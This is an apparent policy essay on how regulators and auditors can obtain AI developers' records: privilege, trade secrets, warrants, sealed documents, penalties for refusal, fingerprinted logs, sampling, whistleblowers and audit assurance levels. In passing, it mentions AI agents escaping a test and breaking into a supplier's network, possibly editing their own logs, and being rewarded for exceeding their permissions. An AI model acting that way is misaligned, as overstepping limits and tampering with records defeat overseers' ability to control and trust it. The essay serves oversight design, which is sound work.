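An AI auditor would probably get the same answer. If the auditor noted that a monitor failed on nine of the forty days checked, a regulator with a subpoena could likely obtain that note. This rule helps regulators but gives developers another reason to be guarded with auditors, so an auditor should not promise that its notes will stay secret. Charnock and colleagues more realistically propose that the evaluator tell the developer about any legal demand, unless the law forbids it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

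### A law against waiver

O'Scannlain's opinion left selective waiver to legislatures, and Congress has already allowed it in some fields. Under a 2006 statute, a bank that gives privileged material to its regulator during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. The regulator can read the bank's legal advice, but a customer suing the bank cannot use that disclosure to obtain it.

An AI statute could apply the same rule when a developer shares privileged records with a regulator or with an auditor it must hire by law. The statute should also preserve the privilege when one agency passes a record to another. A state could adopt this rule for its own courts, but federal judges apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so developers would need an act of Congress for full protection.

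Under the rule, people suing the developer would lose a possible way to get its lawyers' report. This seems acceptable, because they could still get the facts from logs and witnesses, and without the rule the regulator might never get the report. The rule would make sharing safer for the developer but wouldn't require it. Lawmakers could go further and force developers to disclose legal advice, but this would probably backfire, because managers would become reluctant to ask their lawyers whether a risky release was legal.

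### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This usually covers a training method but not an incident log that would merely embarrass the developer, although some entries in the log may reveal how a secret method works.

American courts can order a company to disclose trade secrets as evidence, using protective orders that let an opponent's experts read them. A developer would struggle to justify giving a safety regulator less access than a competitor's experts.

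The main constitutional precedent, Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), concerns what officials do with a secret after they receive it. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they could sell their products. The agency could publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

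The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property. But it found that the government might owe compensation only for data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978 and marked as secret, because the law guaranteed confidentiality during that period. From 1978, the law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose companies' data, and Monsanto still chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block disclosure.

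An AI law should therefore state, before developers submit anything, what officials may publish, and officials should keep any promise of secrecy. Even then, Monsanto might not justify publishing a developer's training methods, because pesticide makers received a government permit in exchange for their data, while American AI developers generally need no permit to release a model. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. In 2002, another federal court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit ingredient lists, which the state could publish.

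Developers would have a much weaker case against an inspector who reads a training method in confidence than against one who publishes it. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential inspection, so the secret would keep its commercial value. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and lawmakers could impose an equivalent duty of confidentiality on private auditors.

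Patent litigation offers a practical model. Charnock and colleagues describe cases in which an opponent's experts read source code on secured computers at the owner's lawyers' offices. The experts cannot remove copies, and every inspection is logged. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could help an inspector find the relevant parts of a large codebase, but the inspector should be able to check those parts in person because a mistake in the summary could hide evidence.

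### Whether inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it held that an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan. An AI regulator's plan could be to visit every large developer once a year.

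The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect them. In New York v. Burger (1987), it applied this exception to a junkyard that dismantled cars. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and must need warrantless inspections to protect that interest. The statute must also make clear to owners that they will be inspected, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over the time, place and scope of inspections.

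The Court read the exception narrowly in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the ordinance because hotelkeepers could not object before a neutral decision-maker without risking punishment. It rejected the argument that hotels were closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

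A court would probably not add a frontier AI developer to that list today. The developer needs no general licence to operate, and the state laws that apply to it are new and mainly require documents. The government could reply that a dangerous model threatens the public far more than a hotel does. This is a decent argument, since the Court mentioned that hotels pose no such danger. A federal licensing scheme with detailed safety rules and regular inspections would make it stronger.

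Lawmakers can avoid the risk of relying on the exception by letting a developer take its objection to a judge before any penalty applies and requiring it to preserve the records in the meantime. Recipients of subpoenas from state attorneys general and demands from the Federal Trade Commission can already object this way. A short deadline would limit the delay. Penalties should not accumulate while a judge considers a reasonable objection, because a developer could otherwise argue that it had to risk ruinous penalties to be heard.

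The Constitution restricts governments, so it does not stop an auditor from entering under a contract with the developer. The question is harder when the law requires the developer to admit a private auditor. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged the tests. A developer could use that decision against such an auditor, which is another reason to include a right of review.

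### Letting someone else decide

A developer should have to list every record it withholds. In federal lawsuits, a party that claims privilege must describe each document well enough for its opponent to assess the claim, without revealing the protected contents. Lawyers call this list a privilege log. A useful entry might describe a twelve-page memorandum of August 14 from the general counsel to the chief executive about liability for an AI agent's escape. An entry for "various legal documents" would be too vague for an inspector to challenge.

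If the log entry does not settle the dispute, a judge can often read the document privately. The trial judge in the KBR case did this, although he then applied the wrong legal test. California state judges can examine an alleged trade secret this way, but they generally cannot order a party to reveal an alleged lawyer-client communication to rule on whether it is privileged. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge would have to decide lawyer-client privilege claims mainly from the circumstances, which makes a detailed log more important.

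A judge who lacks the time or technical knowledge to review thousands of files can appoint a neutral reviewer, often called a special master. In 2018, a federal judge in New York appointed a retired judge to sort records that the FBI had seized from Michael Cohen, a lawyer for President Trump. For AI files, a retired judge could rule on privilege while an independent engineer decided which parts of a training method mattered for safety. The engineer should not work for a competitor, and the developer should not be able to veto the appointment without a good reason.

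Officials in the European Union can take a disputed document without reading it. In February 2003, European Commission staff investigating a suspected cartel searched premises of Akzo Nobel, a chemicals company, in England. The company claimed that a manager's memorandum was legally privileged. The officials could not resolve the claim on the spot, so they sealed copies of the memorandum in an envelope and took it with them.

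In this procedure, the company first explains why it considers the document privileged. Officials may glance at the document's heading and layout, unless even that would reveal the contents. If they remain unconvinced, they seal a copy in an envelope, and the Commission must issue a formal decision before opening it. The company then has about two months to challenge the decision in court and can ask the court to keep the envelope shut while the case continues. In competition cases, the company may also ask a hearing officer, who is independent of the investigators, for an opinion.

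The officials searching Akzo's offices sealed only some of the disputed papers. They copied others openly, including two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer, because they thought those papers were clearly not privileged. An EU court later ruled that the company should have had a chance to go to court first, but agreed that the papers were not privileged. In 2010, the EU's highest court confirmed that privilege in competition investigations does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

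EU privilege also generally requires a lawyer who is entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. EU courts seem likely to apply these rules to the AI Act, in which case a report by an American developer's in-house lawyers could be privileged in the United States but not in the EU. A developer that gave the AI Office such a report to avoid a fine would probably argue in American courts that it had been compelled to do so, but the courts might disagree.

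Sealing prevents the company from altering or losing a document while the parties argue about it, which a log cannot do. But it does not guarantee a quick ruling. The Akzo dispute lasted more than seven years, far longer than AI developers keep most models in use. An AI statute should therefore require a first ruling within weeks and make the developer hand over undisputed files immediately.

### Five files after an escape

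Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a supplier's network. A federal regulator subpoenas five files from the developer. The developer objects to each, and no statute protects it from waiver. The rules above would support roughly these decisions.

| File | What the inspector reads | What stays sealed | What the inspector may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-led incident report | The log entry for the report, the names of staff interviewed, and any attached records that already existed | Interviews and legal analysis | That the report exists and the developer withheld it |
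| Raw incident log | All relevant entries | Working passwords and unrelated user data | A timeline, counts and short extracts |
| Training method | The parts that may explain the escape, on a secured computer | Unrelated code and settings | A general description of the fault |
| Board minute | What directors knew, asked and decided | Legal advice | Whether the board knew of the risk and how it responded |
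| Biological-risk evaluation | The full evaluation, in a secure room | All copies of the hazardous details, which stay in the room | The overall result and the test's main limitations |

The regulator should probably not spend months fighting for the lawyer-led report. It can interview the same engineers and may learn more by asking its own questions. But if the developer's safety team writes a similar report after every incident and the lawyers only put their names on this one, a judge should examine the claim of privilege closely, because the company would have produced the report without needing legal advice. If Congress had passed a law under which giving a report to the regulator did not waive privilege, the developer could share even a privileged report without helping the people suing it.

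Objections to releasing the raw log are the easiest to answer. The log does not become privileged because an engineer emailed it to a lawyer, or a trade secret because it is embarrassing. Where possible, the inspector should get the log directly from the system that recorded it and compare it with the lawyers' copy. The developer can redact passwords that still work, but it should mark each redaction so that the inspector can ask a neutral reviewer to check it.

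Suppose the regulator suspects that, during training, the developer rewarded agents for completing tasks without checking whether they had stayed within their permissions. The inspector needs to see the reward rules and a sample of the tasks, but may not need the code that makes training fast or cheap. If the developer says a settings file is irrelevant, the independent engineer can read it and decide whether that is true. The inspector could then publish the finding about rewards. This would help the public understand the escape but be of little use to a competitor.

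The board minute probably combines business and legal discussion. Directors may have debated delaying a release before the general counsel advised them on the risk of lawsuits. The lawyer's presence does not make the whole meeting privileged, so the inspector should see the debate and the decision. The developer should remove the legal advice before handing over the minute and record the removal in its log. If it hands over the advice too, as Toberoff did with his documents, it may lose the privilege against everyone.

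The developer has little basis for claiming privilege over the biological-risk evaluation if its safety team runs such tests routinely. It has good reason to control copies, but an inspector with the right expertise should read all the prompts and answers, since a summary would not show whether the test was too easy or the scoring too lenient. If the government has classified the results, the inspector will also need security clearance, even if the developer is willing to share them.

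## Penalising refusal and detecting missing records

A developer that loses its legal objections can still refuse to hand over a file, or hand over everything else and conceal the file's existence. If it refuses openly, the inspector knows what is missing, so the law only has to make refusing worse for the developer than disclosing. But a penalty does little against concealment until someone notices that the file is missing.

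### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that disclosing an incident log would cost a developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Even if the developer were certain to pay that fine, it would still save $99 million by refusing to disclose the log. The EU AI Act allows fines of 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine of that size deters refusal if the developer has more than a one in six chance of paying it, because the expected fine is then more than $100 million.

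Concealment can easily push the chance that low. Suppose the regulator has a 60% chance of bringing a case against an open refusal and an 80% chance of winning it. The developer then has a 48% chance of paying, and the expected fine is $288 million. If the developer hides the log instead, and the chance that anyone notices is 30%, the chance of paying falls to about 14% and the expected fine to $86 million. Disclosing the log would be better for the developer than refusing openly, but hiding it would be better still.

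These calculations assume that the developer cares only about money and can keep the file secret after paying the fine. A regulator can make the second assumption false by demanding the file as well as the fine, so that refusing only postpones the $100 million loss.

### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty | Why a developer might give in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | It hurts a small company | A large developer can treat it as a fee for secrecy |
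| Fine scaled to turnover | It grows with the company | The maximum may be far above what the regulator imposes, and a start-up with a dangerous model may have little turnover |
| Daily payments | Each day of refusal costs more | A rich company can hold out for months |
| Contempt of court | A judge can keep adding fines, or jail someone, until the file arrives | The regulator needs a court order first |
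| Personal liability | Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders | Prosecutors usually have to prove what one person knew or failed to do |
| Loss of market access | The developer loses the product's revenue | It does not affect models that the developer never sells |
| Presumption against the refuser | Hiding the file no longer helps | It needs a dispute in which the missing fact matters |

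Daily fines can take a long time to work. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors complete technical information about its server software. Two years later, it fined the company €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, for failing to do so. Microsoft said it was trying to comply, but after six months under the threat of daily fines it still had not supplied complete documents. At $1 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, a fine would take 100 days to reach $100 million. If the daily rate doubled every week, the total would pass $100 million within four weeks.

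Personal liability gives an executive a reason to ask how carefully staff searched for a file. American executives who knowingly certify false financial reports for a public company can go to prison. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its replies to information demands. Prosecutors can charge that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a refusal. An AI law could require a named executive to certify that a search was complete and to list the databases it covered.

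Courts have made presumptions against parties who withhold evidence since at least 1722, when a chimney sweep's boy sued a London goldsmith whose apprentice had kept the stones from a jewel the boy had found. The goldsmith would not produce the stones, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality when it set the damages. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model has the dangerous ability that a missing evaluation tested for, and require precautions to match. The developer could end the presumption by producing the file. American federal courts let a jury assume the worst about lost electronic records only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of them. This is fair to a company whose server failed, but intent is hard to prove for an inspector who cannot see why a log disappeared. A clear duty to keep the log would help, because the developer would at least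 have to explain the loss.

### When refusal makes a drug illegal to sell

American drug law attaches the penalty for obstructing an inspection to the product. Since 2012, a drug has counted as "adulterated" if the owner of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017, according to the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024). The agency doesn't have to show that the product is contaminated or badly made, which is what "adulterated" normally suggests.

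Federal law bans interstate trade in adulterated drugs, and a court can order the owner to destroy them or bring them into compliance, according to the statute as published by Justia. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls the rule a powerful bargaining tool, since a company must either open its factory and records or lose permission to sell. The rule also works on factories abroad, because the FDA can keep a foreign plant's drugs out of the United States even though it cannot force its way in. American law similarly provides for a ban on trading Chinese companies' shares if US inspectors cannot read their auditors' papers.

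The rule covers partial and disguised refusals as well as outright ones. In the FDA's view, a company may be limiting an inspection if it supplies only some of the requested records, redacts information that inspectors are entitled to see, deletes columns from a spreadsheet, or locks a worksheet so that inspectors cannot search or sort it. A company may be delaying an inspection if it leaves an inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents for an unreasonable time. The list would need few changes to cover AI developers, who might, for example, export an incident log without the column that records each incident's severity.

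A company can avoid the label with a reasonable explanation, for example that the records are in a distant warehouse, need translating or are too numerous to collect at once. The guidance is not binding, so a company can dispute the agency's reading of the statute in court.

For a large developer, losing access to the market would cost far more than most fines. If a model earned $5 billion a year, a month off the market would cost its developer about $417 million, four times the cost of disclosing the log in the earlier example. The threat also grows with the model's value, so legislators don't have to update the size of the penalty.

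Copying the drug rule word for word would leave large gaps, however. The FDA's ordinary inspection power excludes finances, pricing and much research data. A developer would call most of its safety evaluations research, so an AI statute should explicitly open them to inspection. A sales ban also means little for an internal model like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers would have to restrict the developer's own use of such a model, or stop the developer from releasing others.

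The regulator might also hesitate to use the power. If hospitals and thousands of companies relied on a model, withdrawing it over one missing log would punish them as well as the developer. Blocking the developer's next release until the log arrived would be a more believable threat, since nobody depends on an unreleased model. The developer should also be able to take a reasonable objection to a judge before the ban applies, for the same constitutional reasons that apply to other inspections.

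### The broken seal at E.ON

On May 29, 2006, officials from the European Commission and Germany's competition authority began searching the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, which they suspected of anti-competitive agreements. They had not finished by evening, so they locked the documents they had selected inside a room and stuck a plastic seal across the door and its frame. The word "VOID" appears on such a seal if someone peels it off. By the next morning, "VOID" was visible all over the seal, which had moved about two millimetres. The officials had taken the key with them, but E.ON later told them that another 20 master keys opened the same door.

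E.ON blamed other causes, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012). It submitted three expert reports on how the seal reacted to stress, age, humidity and a cleaning product, and statements from 20 keyholders that they had not opened the door. The Commission obtained the same cleaning product from E.ON's cleaners and tested it. In January 2008, it fined the company €38 million for breaking the seal "at least negligently". The General Court upheld the fine in 2010, and the Court of Justice in 2012.

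The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room. This was essential because, according to the Commission's decision, quoted in Jones Day's *Broken Seal in EC Dawn Raid* (2011), the officials had not fully catalogued or copied the documents and could no longer tell whether any were missing. The Court also held that a company cannot rebut the evidence of a broken seal merely by suggesting that the seal might have been defective. An AI statute could apply the same approach to electronic logs by penalising a developer for breaking a log's tamper protection, so that the regulator would not have to prove what the deleted entries contained.

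The Commission wrote that breaking a seal "cannot pay off" and refused to let the novelty of the penalty weaken its deterrent effect, according to Mondaq. But the €38 million fine was only 0.14% of E.ON Energie's turnover. The Court's press release, *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), noted that the Commission could have charged 1% for the seal and up to 10% for an illegal agreement. A company facing the full 10% would therefore gain by breaking a seal if the missing papers cut its chance of that fine by more than 1.4 percentage points. On these figures, the fine was far too low to deter a company with something serious to hide, though there is no evidence that E.ON made such a calculation. The Court had to decide only whether the fine was excessive, and held that it was not.

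The same caution could undermine the AI Act. The Commission fined E.ON about 14% of the maximum for a broken seal. At 14% of the $600 million maximum, the developer with $20 billion in turnover would pay $84 million. It would save money by withholding its $100 million log even if it were certain to be fined.

### When a financial auditor cannot see the evidence

Financial auditors can change the opinion they sign if a client withholds records, though they cannot fine the client. A restriction that prevents an auditor from gathering the evidence it needs is called a scope limitation. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, the auditor first asks managers to remove the restriction. If the managers refuse, the auditor tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence.

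If no other evidence is good enough, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when the possible error is important but confined to part of the accounts, such as the value of one warehouse's stock. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor should withdraw where it can, or else disclaim an opinion, which means stating that it cannot reach one. Under the American standard, AS 3105, an auditor should also ordinarily disclaim when the client significantly restricts the audit.

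Brundage and colleagues cite both standards as precedents for drawing adverse inferences when an AI developer refuses access without good reason, but the standards don't go that far. An auditor that disclaims an opinion says it cannot tell whether the accounts are right. It needs evidence of a serious error to give an "adverse" opinion, which says that they are wrong. An AI auditor that could not see June's monitoring logs could likewise report that the developer had not shown its monitor worked in June, but not that the monitor had failed. If lawmakers want the stronger inference, they will have to write it into the AI rules.

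An auditor's disclaimer of opinion hurts a public company because regulators and lenders act on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept annual accounts with a disclaimer or a scope qualification, and a company that cannot file acceptable accounts may lose its stock market listing. Lenders often require a clean opinion and may be able to demand early repayment if the company doesn't get one. The company can't quietly switch to a more lenient auditor, because it must announce the change within four business days and describe certain disagreements. The departing auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's description.

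An AI developer would need to face similar losses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for high-stakes uses, and that insurers get clear rules on covering AI risks. A defence ministry could refuse to renew a contract after a disclaimed audit, and an insurer could refuse to cover incidents involving the system the auditor could not examine. Illinois could amend its Act so that a disclaimed report would not satisfy the audit requirement.

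Buyers would have to decide in advance which limitations they will tolerate in an AI audit. If every audit comes with a page of qualifications, buyers will probably stop reading the qualifications. For example, a buyer could accept a missing record about an abandoned prototype but reject any audit in which the developer withheld incident logs for the model on sale.

### Keeping track of the files

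An inspector cannot expect to find records that the developer was free to delete. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen. This requirement covers incidents the developer has already recognised as serious. A better rule would also cover the raw logs in which someone might discover unrecognised ones, and would make the developer record what it deletes, when and why.

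The developer should also keep an inventory that numbers and dates every file as soon as it is created. If the inventory skips from incident 4,016 to incident 4,018, the inspector can ask about 4,017. But a developer that compiles the inventory just before an inspection can leave out an embarrassing file and renumber the rest.

Cryptographic fingerprints can prevent this. A program called a hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string alone. A short, predictable file needs random characters added first, or an outsider could guess its contents and check the guess by hashing it.

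A developer could send the fingerprints of each day's log entries to an outside body, which would record when they arrived. Years later, an inspector could compute a file's fingerprint again and compare it with the deposited one. A match shows that the developer has not altered the file since the deposit. If a fingerprint has no matching file, a record is missing. The developer can also include each entry's fingerprint in the next entry, so that removing one breaks the chain. The outside body would not need to read the files, so developers could not easily object that the scheme would expose their secrets.

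A fingerprint can show that a record existed and has not changed, but not that the record is true. Records that never enter the system get no fingerprint, so it is best to fingerprint automatically, before anyone knows which entries will be embarrassing. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could not rule out that agents had edited their own records. They could have checked for later edits if fingerprints had been sent outside OpenAI's network as the agents worked.

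### Sampling from an independent list

Inspectors can check for missing files without reading everything if they have a list of records that ought to exist. They pick entries at random and ask for the matching files. If the list is long and 5% of the files are missing, inspectors who request 59 files have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 59 exist is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%.

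This assumes that the list does not come from the developer alone. If the developer removed the same files from both the list and the archive, the inspector would find every file drawn from the list, however large the sample. A cloud provider's bills can supply an independent list of large training runs, and a software supplier may have its own record of security alerts. Brundage and colleagues describe a related method called compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. Heavy unexplained use could indicate a model that the auditor does not know about. Developers that own their data centres control much of this evidence, so the inspector would need measurements that the developer could not edit.

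Random sampling is much better at finding widespread gaps than at finding a single missing file. If 1% of files are missing, the inspector needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, and if 0.1% are missing, nearly 3,000. If the developer has hidden one file out of 10,000, 59 draws have only a 0.6% chance of finding it. A gap doesn't prove concealment, since a server may have failed. The inspector should ask for an explanation and draw a larger sample if the explanation isn't convincing.

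Interviews and cross-checks are better than random sampling for finding one important file, because they start from evidence that the file should exist. An inspector could ask ten engineers separately to describe the worst incident of the past year, then request the report on each one. If an alert log shows that a monitor flagged an agent on August 3, someone should have recorded a response. The inspector can also compare private test results with the published ones.

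### Employees who know what is missing

Staff can reveal records that are missing from every log and inventory. Concealment becomes riskier as more people learn about it. If 20 employees know about a hidden log and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. That is twice the one-in-six chance needed to make the $600 million fine a deterrent, if a report always leads to payment. But the employees' decisions are not really independent, because an event such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could make all of them less willing to report at the same time.

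Large developers in California must let staff who manage critical risks report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation, according to Kodama and Chen. Internal reporting helps when managers don't know that files are missing, but a manager who ordered the concealment may be able to suppress the complaint. In Europe, staff can report to the AI Office through an online tool. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection from retaliation, but an engineer in San Francisco would usually have to rely on American law.

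Brundage and colleagues would go further and pay bounties to people who reveal theft or undisclosed computing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At 10%, an engineer whose evidence led to a $600 million fine would receive $60 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Bounties may attract false claims, so a regulator should pay only when the evidence leads to a penalty or to the missing file.

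### The AI Assurance Levels

These methods differ greatly in cost, and few audits will use all of them. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Readers can judge how much an audit could have detected from its AI Assurance Level (AAL), one of four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor uses | Omissions it can detect | Omissions it can miss |
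|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal information and the company's statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, incident records, log samples and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results and careless practices in the areas examined | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and problems outside the sample |
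| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to all models, continuous monitoring and the power to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

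The levels help readers interpret a favourable report. An auditor that finds nothing wrong at AAL-1 has largely taken the company's word about which records exist, and even at AAL-2 it assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. A government that wants to know whether a developer has hidden a model therefore needs at least AAL-3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

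By this scale, Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI has an AAL-1 duration and some AAL-2 access, such as access to safety case documents. It could produce valuable findings about the material it covers, but a clean result would not be evidence that OpenAI has no troubling files outside that material.

### What the double-blind test showed

Some files stay closed because neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to reveal its secrets. If an evaluator sends test questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can see them and might train its next model on them, even by accident. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, they could be stolen. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested a way to avoid both risks with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works.

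In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the data centre should not be able to read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, and each side checks this fingerprint before sending in its code and secrets. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have approved it. Because some of the code may itself be secret, each side can hide parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

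AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards that no model had processed before. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the test. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used only a public model and public data.

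The test fell short of its design in two important ways. Google could not easily rebuild its model from open-source parts, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that took part, acknowledge both problems. They published the method but no safety score for the model.

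The test is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can work together without exchanging their secrets, which weakens one common reason for refusing access. It shows very little about documents, because the signed fingerprint identified software and no part of the test examined Google's incident logs, board minutes or earlier evaluations. The test also could not reveal whether Google had other models it had not mentioned. Even for the model in question, an evaluator would need to check separately that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use.

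Inspectors could adapt the method for documents. A developer could load its incident logs into an enclave, where the inspector could search them without revealing the search terms to the developer. The developer would not have to release the full logs, but the search would cover only what it had loaded. If the developer had already deposited fingerprints of its files with an outside body, the software could check that every fingerprinted file was present before the search began, but it could not detect that a file was missing if nobody had fingerprinted it.

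## When public auditors are blocked by the bodies they oversee

Governments have long audited their own departments under laws that give auditors access to records, but some departments have still refused to provide them. The auditors in the three disputes below all had a legal right to read files, but none obtained a court order enforcing it.

### The Inspector General and "all records"

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct inside a US government department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave these officials access to "all records" available to their department that related to its work. Congress extended the Act to the Justice Department in 1988, and for about two decades the department let its inspector general read some of its most sensitive files, including those on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

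In 2010, the FBI's lawyers began to object to giving the Justice Department's Inspector General some records. Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, told a Senate committee that the lawyers wanted to withhold grand jury evidence (a grand jury decides in secret whether to charge a suspect), wiretapped conversations and certain credit information. They also listed about ten other categories, including medical records and anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

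The FBI argued that separate secrecy laws protected these records. The objection was serious because a court could punish an official who wrongly disclosed grand jury evidence. To resolve this, the department let the attorney general or deputy attorney general grant permission, but only after finding that the inspector general's review would help them manage the department.

Horowitz, then the inspector general, eventually got the records he needed for each review, but he sometimes waited months and usually had to take the matter to senior officials himself. The disputes held up reviews of Operation Fast and Furious, a botched gun-trafficking investigation, and of what agencies had shared with each other before the Boston Marathon bombing. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the government, replied that the department had cooperated in good faith and had introduced a faster process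 that April. The inspector general still had to ask the people he was investigating for permission.

### Why "all" was not enough

In May 2014, the deputy attorney general asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that settles legal questions for the executive branch, whether the FBI was right. The office took 14 months to answer. Lawyers from the department that was withholding the records therefore decided the dispute.

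The Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) concluded that the secrecy laws allowed disclosure for most but not all of the inspector general's work. For example, he could read wiretap material to review how the FBI ran criminal investigations, but not to conduct a routine financial audit.

The lawyers held that a secrecy law prevailed over the access right where the two conflicted. They would not assume that Congress had lifted protection for highly sensitive private information unless it had clearly done so. They also applied the principle that a specific rule normally beats a general one, whichever came first. The word "all" made the access right broad, but it did not show that Congress had decided to override grand jury secrecy. A 1978 Senate report had also described the access right as subject to other statutes.

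The same reasoning can protect company secrets. In 1988, the office concluded that a law protecting trade secrets held by the Food and Drug Administration overrode the general access right of Congress's auditor. An AI regulator with a right to "all records" could face the same objection when it asked another agency for a developer's files.

The opinion affected other departments too. Horowitz reported a preliminary count of more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure, any of which an agency might now cite to withhold records. According to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who supported the inspectors general, several agencies cited the opinion when they withheld or delayed records.

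Congress needed three attempts to fix the wording:

| Law | What it provided | Did it override the secrecy laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General Act, 1978 | Access to "all records" | No, because it did not address conflicts with other laws |
| Spending law, December 2014 | No money to deny access, except under "an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the 1978 Act | No, because the secrecy laws could themselves count as such limitations |
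| Spending law, December 2015 | No money to deny access under any law, unless that law expressly mentions the inspector general and limits access | Yes, until the end of September 2016 |
| Inspector General Empowerment Act, December 2016 | Timely access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", with a similar exception | Yes, with no expiry date |

The FBI kept to its position after the 2014 law, and the inspector general told Congress of four failures to comply. The 2015 wording worked because it covered every conflicting law without listing them. The Office of Legal Counsel had upheld the FBI's objections, but its *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) concluded that the department now had to disregard them. Reaching that conclusion had taken more than five years, and the permanent fix took another eight months.

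### What the 2016 Act left open

The U.S. *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* still lets senior officials refuse inspectors general's requests in some cases. If an inspector general outside the Justice Department asks for grand jury material, the attorney general has 15 days to decide. The attorney general must grant the request unless access would likely cause one of five harms, such as interfering with a prosecution, and must explain any denial to Congress within 30 days.

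The Justice Department's inspector general does not have to follow this procedure. But the attorney general could already stop that inspector general's audits to protect undercover operations, national security and some other interests, and the Act also let the attorney general block access to the sensitive information. The energy secretary gained a similar power over nuclear secrets.

These exceptions are better than the old permission system because a senior official has to give written reasons and Congress finds out. Inspectors general must also report to Congress when their departments restrict or significantly delay access. But the Act does not let inspectors general challenge a refusal in court.

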